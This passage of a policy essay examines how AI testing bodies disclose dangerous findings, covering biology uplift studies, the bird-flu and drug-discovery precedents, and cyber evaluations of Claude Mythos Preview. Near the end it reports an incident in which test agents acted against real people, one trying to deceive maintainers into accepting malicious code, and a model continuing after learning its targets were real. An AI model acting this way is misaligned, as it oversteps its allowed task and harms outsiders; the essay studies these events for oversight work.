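A testing body could avoid some of the unfairness by choosing recipients by what they can fix. In the hospital example, the maker of the booking system can protect the clinic and the largest hospital with the same update, so neither needs to be told before the other. But when each organisation has to protect itself, the fairest choice may be to warn everyone at once, even though attackers will hear the warning too.

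### Delays that never end

A temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because the official who imposed it moves to another job and nobody gets into trouble for leaving it in place.

Software researchers often set a deadline for publishing a flaw. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped publish a copy of GPT-2 while a master's student, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay for a software flaw was often only about a month. He thought OpenAI's delay of several months in releasing GPT-2 was too long by comparison.

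A fixed deadline for release would be reckless for some weapons findings, because they may be just as dangerous when it arrives. Navaie's review date is safer but weaker, since the committee must reconsider the restriction but can renew it each time. The right to challenge an overdue restriction helps only if someone outside the committee follows the log.

A body could publish some parts of a finding by default and keep others secret by default. It might release the score, which is safer to publish, after 90 days unless a senior official signed a reason for waiting, and keep the transcripts closed until a committee chose to open them.

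### When the holder of a finding judges the risk

In all these plans, someone has to judge the risk, and that person usually works for the body that holds the finding. Testers may see dangers that outsiders would miss, but they may also be tempted to call a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing, for example because it shows an earlier test was badly run.

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture published rules that sorted dangerous information into levels of secrecy. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) objected that the company gave no concrete reasons for putting information in one level or another beyond the discretion of an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who faced no consequences for a mistake. He also credited Conjecture with being the only company to have published such a policy, which at least let outsiders criticise it.

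Navaie's committee is an improvement, because its members must give reasons and sign them. Still, the lead researcher sits on it, and Navaie accepts that a rich organisation could produce paperwork that looks convincing but means little.

The law can also discourage disclosure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that a developer, tester or government body could face legal trouble or damage to its reputation for disclosing a danger before anyone had a remedy. They suggested legal protection for those who disclose dangers early. This protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous product by reporting it.

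Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, addressed a similar conflict of interest inside AI companies. They want independent evaluators to work in a company's offices, with access like an employee's, and to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, but it couldn't remove a passage merely for being unfavourable, because the evaluators would keep editorial control. The evaluators would also tell readers whether any cuts affected the report's conclusions.

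If an intelligence agency asked a government tester to remove two pages from a report on a model's hacking skills, an independent reviewer with clearance could read the pages and state publicly whether they changed the conclusion. The statement would give an attacker almost no help. Its value to everyone else would depend on who chose the reviewer and whether the reviewer could refuse to sign it.

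## Chemical and biological findings: where a published danger may have no quick fix

Supporters of openness, secrecy and tiered release disagree first about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published finding. In chemistry and biology, defenders start at a disadvantage. When testers find a flaw in a web browser, its maker can send most users a repair within days, but no similar update can protect people from a virus or a poison. Reporting that an AI model is good at helping people work with a dangerous virus doesn't make the virus easier to treat. A new vaccine takes months at best to develop, and longer to reach everyone who needs it. Antidotes exist for some poisons, but they help only if hospitals have stocked them in advance.

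A warning can still be useful because an attacker with a dangerous idea also needs materials and advice, and defenders can make both harder to get.

### Defences that can use a warning

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If testers found that a model could help a customer get past those checks, the companies could update their screening software, which is roughly the closest biological equivalent to a software patch. Testers could send the details privately, because there are few enough companies to contact and the public couldn't use the details to protect itself. The update would not affect orders placed with a company that doesn't screen.

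Controls on *precursors*, the ingredients of chemical weapons, are harder to adjust in secret. Governments keep lists of precursors whose sale they restrict or monitor, and if officials learned that model outputs were pointing users to an unlisted one, they could add it. But suppliers have to know what is on the list, so adding the chemical would reveal part of the finding. Officials could instead quietly ask suppliers to report unusual orders, though this would work better for a rare chemical than for one that thousands of factories buy every week.

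The developer of a closed model can often act fastest, by strengthening the model's safeguards. UK AISI compared the biological safeguards of two unnamed systems and found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to bypass them. One took 10 minutes using an already public attack, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The problem is much worse for open-weight models, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. A warning about an open-weight model therefore comes too late to fix that model, though it may help improve the next one.

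AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but few malicious people can use it. Governments can use that time to work on slower defences such as vaccines, disease monitoring and better ventilation. These defences are the reason not to conclude too quickly that a danger with no quick fix should stay secret. A defence that takes five years to build requires earlier warning than a quick fix does, and it requires public money, which is hard to request without telling the public about the danger.

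A health ministry planning such defences mainly needs the main result and the trend. The developer needs the transcripts, and a DNA company needs to know what kind of order to look for. None of them benefits from making the transcripts public.

### AISI's findings on novices and laboratory work

Much of what UK AISI has published about biology comes from written tests. One set of questions asks what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and AISI reported that the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or about 83%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish.

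AISI's summary describes the best systems as "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. That figure is based on the systems' written answers to questions, which other AI models marked. It does not mean that the systems rescued 90% more experiments, as a hurried reader might assume.

Another result is closer to uplift. AISI asked people without scientific training to write *protocols* (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for producing a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used the internet alone. The confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the result, ran from 2.8 to 7.9, and even 2.8 would be a large effect.

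An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. If 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to 54 successes in 100 with AI, or 2.7 times as many. If only 2 of 100 succeeded with the internet alone, the same odds ratio would mean about 9 successes with AI. AISI did not publish either group's success rate, so readers can't tell whether success with AI was still rare or had become common.

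The news site Transformer made this mistake in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The article reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely" and that AISI had tested this in a real laboratory. AISI had scored protocols with a marking scheme and tried a selection of them in a laboratory to check that the scheme was sound. It did not report that the non-experts had carried out their own protocols.

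A determined reader can work out a little about the study's size from the width of its interval. If this is a standard 95% interval, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need at least about 260 independent protocols to produce it. But the study may have involved far fewer people if each wrote several protocols.

UK AISI published much less evidence for its claim about practical work. It wrote that, in its own studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with help from an AI model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It did not report the number of participants, the success rate, the names of the models or tasks, or any comparison group.

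The claim that novices "can succeed" would be true whether one in 50 succeeded or 40 in 50 did. Without a comparison group, nobody can calculate uplift. Using the model may be linked to success because keen people do more of everything, including asking the model questions.

AISI had hoped to release more of this work, but in late November 2026, nearly a year after the report came out, its blog index still listed no post devoted to the novice studies.

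### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a much more detailed study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

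All participants did the same five tasks, which together resembled the work of producing a virus but used harmless materials. Staff gave safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

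In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices finish the sequence.

The trial also couldn't rule out a large effect. There were only nine successes in total, so the AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been anything from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

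There are some hints of a smaller benefit. On growing cells, the core task completed most often, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

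The participants' experience suggests why strong test scores didn't lead to finished work. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices were ill-equipped to notice the errors. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

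AISI remarked that heavier users did better. In their trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real link, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

The trial also does not contradict AISI's result on written protocols, because AI may help much more with writing a protocol than with carrying it out. Hong and colleagues warned in February against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, and by November 2026 even the newest model in their trial was more than a year old.

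### How far a reader can check each result

| | AISI's study of written protocols | AISI's laboratory studies | The randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Number not given | Number not given | 153 |
| Comparison group | Internet alone | None reported | Internet alone |
| Result | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Novices "can succeed" | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Models | Not named | Not named | Named, with the dates when new ones arrived |
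| Tasks | Kind of procedure given | Described only as "hard" | Five tasks, with the standard for passing each |
| Plan registered in advance | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

Anyone can recalculate the trial's main result from the four numbers behind its two percentages. Readers can also see that Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, and that they replaced their original statistical test. They made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so they were unlikely to be trying to improve the result. If they had published only the main result, readers could not have asked about either change.

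They also published their analysis code and statistical plan. The paper's lists of available data and code don't include the participants' conversations with the models, so this release, though generous, also seems to have been partial.

Before the trial was published, an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Two of the funders each had a seat on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, which had an interest in a reassuring result. The trial's registered plan and blind judging protect against bias better than the board does.

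Most of what AISI left out, including the number of participants, the two success rates and whether there was a comparison group, would not have helped an attacker make a virus. The exact tasks and the conversations in which the models helped most might be more sensitive. AISI may have been brief for an ordinary reason, such as wanting to finish a proper paper first. But the claim that barriers to risky research "are eroding" matters for policy, and AISI could have supported it with one more paragraph of harmless numbers.

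### Harmless stand-ins for weapons work

Even the most open study in this field can't test how well AI helps people make a real biological or chemical weapon. Running such a test with volunteers, or publishing the results, could break national security laws or breach the treaties that ban these weapons. The risk is greatest for uplift studies with practical work, because successful participants would have made something dangerous. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

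Hong and colleagues went further and made their tasks biologically unrelated, so that nobody could use the product of one in the next to make something harmful. This was sensible, but it meant no participant completed a continuous project. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warned readers not to conclude from the trial that novices could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

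The results of a proxy task can overstate the danger if the real work is harder because the material can kill the person handling it. They can also understate the danger if the proxy includes a difficult step that an attacker could avoid.

Suppose AI raises the number of novices who pass a proxy task from 10 in 100 to 15 in 100. If one in ten of those who pass could also do the real task, the number who could do it rises from 1 to 1.5. If half could, it rises from 5 to 7.5. AI increases the number by half in both cases, but the danger is five times as large in the second, and a reader cannot tell from the proxy task's results which case is real. Specialists have to judge that, and some of what they know is classified, particularly about how states use AI.

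Government laboratories may be able to run more realistic tests, because the weapons treaties allow some work for protective purposes, but those results are also the most likely to be secret. The public is therefore likely to see the evidence that is easiest to check but furthest from the danger, and few people can check the more realistic evidence that officials see. A body that publishes only a proxy result should at least explain how far its specialists think the result carries over to the real danger, and how much they disagree.

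### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists argued about partial release long before anyone tested chatbots. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's Dutch team submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's American team submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers were about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. The teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people.

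US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board could not order anyone to change a paper (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but its members had security clearance, which most scientists lack. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012).

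In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, Berns, Casadevall and other board members (2012) wrote that the board had found an unusually large potential for public harm and judged that it exceeded the benefits of full publication. In the version published in *Nature*, they also wrote that now that people knew such a virus was possible, society could prepare in case one arose naturally.

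The journals agreed to the cuts, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked NSABB to look at revised versions of the papers. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further review and revision.

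The board changed its advice partly because new information in the revised papers made the research seem less dangerous to members than it had at first. New evidence that understanding the mutations could help public health workers watch for dangerous strains also swayed them, though the board did not elaborate, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The board also had a practical reason. Kenneth Berns told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job.

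That failure matters for anyone who wants to publish AI findings in tiers. The board had agreed on what to cut and both journals had accepted the cuts, but nobody had set up a way to share the missing details with a restricted group. A testing body that promises to share details with vetted experts needs a list of those experts, a secure way to reach them and someone assigned to answer their requests.

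An AI tester would probably find this easier than the flu researchers did. Laboratories around the world monitor flu, and they needed the dangerous details because they can't look for a mutation without knowing what it is. A transcript of a chatbot explaining something weapons specialists already know is much less useful to a vaccine laboratory. The people who most need the transcript work at the company that made the chatbot, and the tester already knows how to contact them.

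The dispute also led the US government to issue a policy in March 2012 requiring agencies to review certain kinds of research before funding them, because a finished paper is very hard to contain. Before running a test, a testing body could likewise decide who will receive each part of the result, while nobody yet knows whether the result will embarrass anyone.

We can't tell from the bird flu case whether full publication was safe. The board's second vote approved revised papers, so it was not simply a reversal of the first. Because the redaction plan was abandoned, nobody learned whether sharing the details only with vetted scientists would have worked.

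### The drug-discovery warning of 2022

A decade later, a team of drug designers released part of their work without a government board's involvement. Urbina and colleagues took an AI system that proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones, and redirected it to look for toxic molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an article on cancer drug design, reports that in under six hours the system generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

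The team published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. The experiment showed that someone could easily turn a drug-design system to a harmful purpose. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment did not test whether the new ones would be as toxic as predicted.

Partial release was simpler here than in the bird flu case because defenders could use the warning without the list of molecules. For example, a company that sells drug-design software can decide to check its customers after reading only the headline. The researchers also controlled the files from the beginning, so they didn't have to ask a journal to remove anything or arrange to distribute the missing parts.

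Because the team withheld the new molecules, other chemists can't assess them. They could check the main claim by repeating the experiment, but so could a malicious chemist who hadn't thought of it before reading the paper. The published part still carried what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, however carefully the team protected the data.

AI may also make this kind of withholding less effective. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and what this meant for access controls. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, withholding the tool delays access to it only briefly. Researchers deciding what to leave out of a paper need to consider what readers could fill in with AI models, both now and as the models improve.

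### The attacks that don't happen

There is no public count of people who tried to misuse either piece of research, and the absence of known attacks is weak evidence about whether the publication decisions were right. Suppose that publishing a dangerous finding in full raises the chance of an attack over the next ten years from 1% to 2%. The risk doubles, but the chance of seeing no attack only falls from 99% to 98%, so ten years without an attack would be almost no help in judging which decision was better.

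The same problem affects estimates of the benefits of secrecy. An official can claim that a withheld transcript prevented an attack, and nobody can disprove it.

The benefits of a warning are easier to trace. Flu laboratories know whether they have used the published mutations to monitor birds, and a DNA company knows whether a private warning led it to change its screening. A testing body could ask the people it warned what they did in response, and publish a summary of their answers that doesn't repeat the warning.

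## Cyber findings: where defenders can act on a warning if it comes in time

A software maker can usually repair a flaw with a *patch*, a correction that customers install, but writing and installing it both take time. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If a fix takes 50 days, an attacker who hears of the weakness on the first day has seven weeks to use it, so a warning's value depends heavily on when it arrives.

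### How researchers disclose a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, usually with a deadline for the fix. The researcher sets the deadline or agrees on it with the software's maker, and publishes the details once customers have had some time to install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway, which embarrasses the maker and lets customers protect themselves in other ways, such as switching the program off.

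Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that makers had fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws the team sent them under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline probably helped, but the team had no comparison group of flaws reported without one, and makers may hurry more for Google than for an unknown researcher.

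### Whether disclosure speeds repairs and raises attacks

Publishing a software flaw seems to make the vendor patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied flaws from the early 2000s and estimated that publication made a vendor without a patch nearly 2.5 times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that chance were 4% a week, half of such vendors would have a patch after about 17 weeks. If publication raised it to 10% a week, half would have one in under seven weeks.

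The flaws that became public may have differed from those that stayed private, so the true effect of publicity could be smaller than the estimate. Even the estimated effect is a little weaker than the one assumed in the worked example of tiered release, where publicity cut repair time from 60 days to 20.

The best evidence on attacks appears less favorable to openness. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks using these flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000. But that count includes attacks that failed, and many of the later ones probably hit computers that already had the patch.

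Bilge and Dumitraş also found that attackers had been secretly using a typical flaw for 312 days before it became public. Secrecy protected only the attackers during that time, although they had far fewer victims than after disclosure.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a previously unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. So a private report keeps a flaw secret only until the patch appears, and customers who are slow to install the patch are then in more danger.

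These studies support keeping a repairable flaw private for a short time and then publishing it, but not keeping it secret indefinitely. All three predate today's AI models, which probably make delay more harmful. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in a 2026 review that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws beyond many firms' ability to respond.

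### A flaw and a measurement

AISI and CAISI rarely publish individual software flaws. Most of their cyber results measure what a model can do, such as how far it gets in a simulated attack, and the rules for disclosing flaws are poorly suited to these measurements.

No single company can patch away a model's general hacking skill, so a tester who waited for a fix before publishing a measurement of that skill would never publish. But such a measurement helps attackers less than details of a specific vulnerability would, because they can learn from it that a model is worth trying but not which systems to attack.

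If a model found an unknown flaw in a real product during a test, the transcript would contain that flaw, and the tester could report it privately to the product's maker while publishing the model's score. Failures of AI safeguards are more like software flaws than like scores, because the developer of a closed model can often fix them for all its users at once. In September 2025, UK AISI published work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to safeguard failures.

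### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

The most important measurement in 2026 concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, gave access only to selected technology companies and operators of essential services so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

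AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that companies have since withheld other models from AISI.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on short hacking puzzles that AISI rates as expert level. No model had solved any puzzles at this level before April 2025. But such puzzles test one skill at a time, and a real attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines.

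AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

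Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result of 3 in 10 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, and it finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). On these numbers alone, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

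The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment. In April, AISI had warned readers not to make too much of Mythos Preview's failure there, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't show what it could do with the machinery. Reporting a score of zero without that warning would have reassured readers more than the evidence justified.

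A success rate of 30% is also more alarming if an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But AISI's simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A well-run company might detect a clumsy first attempt and block the attacker from trying again. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in.

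AISI disclosed most of what a reader needs to judge these numbers, including the model's name, the number of attempts, the limit of 100 million tokens per run and the average progress of rival models. It also said that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better. The post doesn't include transcripts or the puzzles.

Publishing within a week was probably right here. Delay would have hidden little from attackers, because Anthropic had already announced the model's abilities. AISI mainly added an independent estimate of how strong those abilities were.

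### How people used the evaluation

Security experts cited the findings widely, according to The New York Times, but their interpretations varied. The news site DIGIT tempered the excitement with AISI's caveats that the model struggled more with complex attacks and that AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, called the evaluation "a warning disguised as a milestone" and a rigorous test of "real-world cyber capabilities".

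Airbus Protect's description overstates the findings, because the networks were simulated and easier to attack than most real ones. DIGIT's account is closer to the evidence, though it shouldn't give much comfort to readers with small, neglected networks. AISI published its caveats with its scores, so anyone can check both accounts against the original.

Outside researchers also combined AISI's results with other evidence. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find on whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, partly because developers usually release such models with filters that AISI switches off for its tests. But people outside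 the companies and governments could compare the two models only because the scores were published.

### The advice to defenders

AISI told organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can access their systems, set up their security properly and keep comprehensive logs. It directed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting against common online attacks. AISI and the NCSC had also published a joint post on how defenders could use AI. In August AISI added that organisations should make cyber security a matter for the board, require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers and join the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

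None of this advice was new, and a hospital manager could have read most of it years earlier, but AISI gave managers a reason to spend money on it now. The advice also didn't help attackers, who already know that old software is easier to break into. For a measurement like this one, officials can publish the warning and the remedy together right away.

Organisations still have to act on a warning. On 27 May Australia's Home Affairs department warned 104 government agencies that AI was shortening the time available to fix flaws, according to a Politico report summarised in ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The warning came only weeks before a breach of Medicare statistics that OpenAI later apologised for. It is unclear from the summary whether the agency had acted on the warning, so the case shows only that a timely warning can still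 be followed by a breach.

The signs are better in Britain, where officials used AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector systems and had them patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nobody has shown that AISI's evaluation prompted this work. The Financial Conduct Authority's review suggests that good controls and enough human oversight matter more in such exercises than the choice of model.

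### How long the warning period lasts

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's members time to fix vulnerabilities before most attackers had a comparable model. That time ends when someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table shows the comparisons for two Chinese models and AISI's estimates of what a run of 100 million tokens would cost at advertised prices.

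| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a long run | $46 | $1.19 |

A similar run with either Opus model cost about $85. So the headline estimate describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the long attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

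AISI treated the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI hadn't tried especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than the gap it measured.

A later result is consistent with the estimate. In the July test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps out of 32, almost the same as the 16 that Opus 4.6 had completed on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Kimi K3 in July, so the gap was about five months if the two tests used the same network and settings.

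A gap of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, would have closed between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview on that schedule, because Mythos Preview had made an unusually large jump. AISI had already had to correct its forecasts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February. It later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

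Keeping a measurement secret can't lengthen the warning period, and the time officials spend deciding whether to warn people uses up part of it.

Suppose a hospital group has 100 known flaws and enough staff to repair six a week, so repairing them all takes about four months. If officials warn the group on the day a new closed model appears, it can finish just before a similar open-weight model arrives four months later. If they spend the first month deciding whether to tell anyone, about a quarter of the flaws will still be open when the open-weight model arrives. With a seven-month gap, the group could still finish in time despite the delay, but nobody knows in advance how long the gap will be.

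Restricted access has the same time limit, but while it lasts, companies with access to the model can repair software that everyone uses. A clinic without access still has to install those repairs, and it will do so sooner if it knows why they matter.

### AISI's failed test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, and by 5 August it had published an account, *Incident Report* (2026).

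AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI named the models and gave the number of runs for each, so readers can calculate how often each one misbehaved. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs between them. The overall figure of 10 in 122 (8%) doesn't show this difference. The percentages are only a rough guide, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent.

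The more awkward disclosures concern AISI itself. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common practice in such tests, but it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to the agent within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also said that the errors didn't fully explain what happened, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

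Four days before the first of these runs, UK AISI published its study of cheating, in which it reported an earlier setup error and an agent that reached outside its task. UK AISI had evidently not finished learning from these problems when it published the study.

AISI handled the August disclosure in much the same order as a researcher reporting a software flaw. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the website where the agents had done much of this, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The public post doesn't name the open-source project or its maintainer, who had done nothing wrong and might have attracted further attacks if named. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that a 35-page technical report set out five factors that may have contributed.

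AISI may have had little choice about going public, because the agents had acted in the open, GitHub's users were going to hear about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. So the episode is better evidence of what AISI will disclose than of whether it would have disclosed a failure outsiders couldn't have noticed.

AISI described the incident more mildly than the facts it reported warranted. It used the phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in its title and called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". He could support this by quoting AISI's technical report, which is a good reason to publish the details along with the official interpretation.

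### What other testers could learn

Any organisation that gives AI agents internet access can compare its own arrangements with the list of mistakes without needing the transcript of an attack. It can check whether its tasks are solvable, whether someone would notice misbehaviour as it happened, and whether its instructions rule out contact with strangers.

In response, Anthropic publicly thanked AISI for its leadership, and OpenAI revealed a separate incident in which a configuration error had let models reach the internet during a test by the evaluation company Irregular (Mint, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, 2026). OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway, but an organisation probably finds it easier to admit a mistake when a respected tester has just admitted a similar one.

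In a statement on the recent test incidents (NCSC, 2026), NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on "detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. He didn't name AISI, but AISI had caught the problem that way, so it had just missed a standard that another part of the British security establishment was publicly setting.

AISI also searched its past transcripts for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). In October it followed up with a study of the causes, in which Mythos 5 kept taking unsanctioned actions even after receiving evidence that its targets were real, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

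Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI's errors are therefore a less complete explanation, since the other models faced similar conditions and mostly behaved better.

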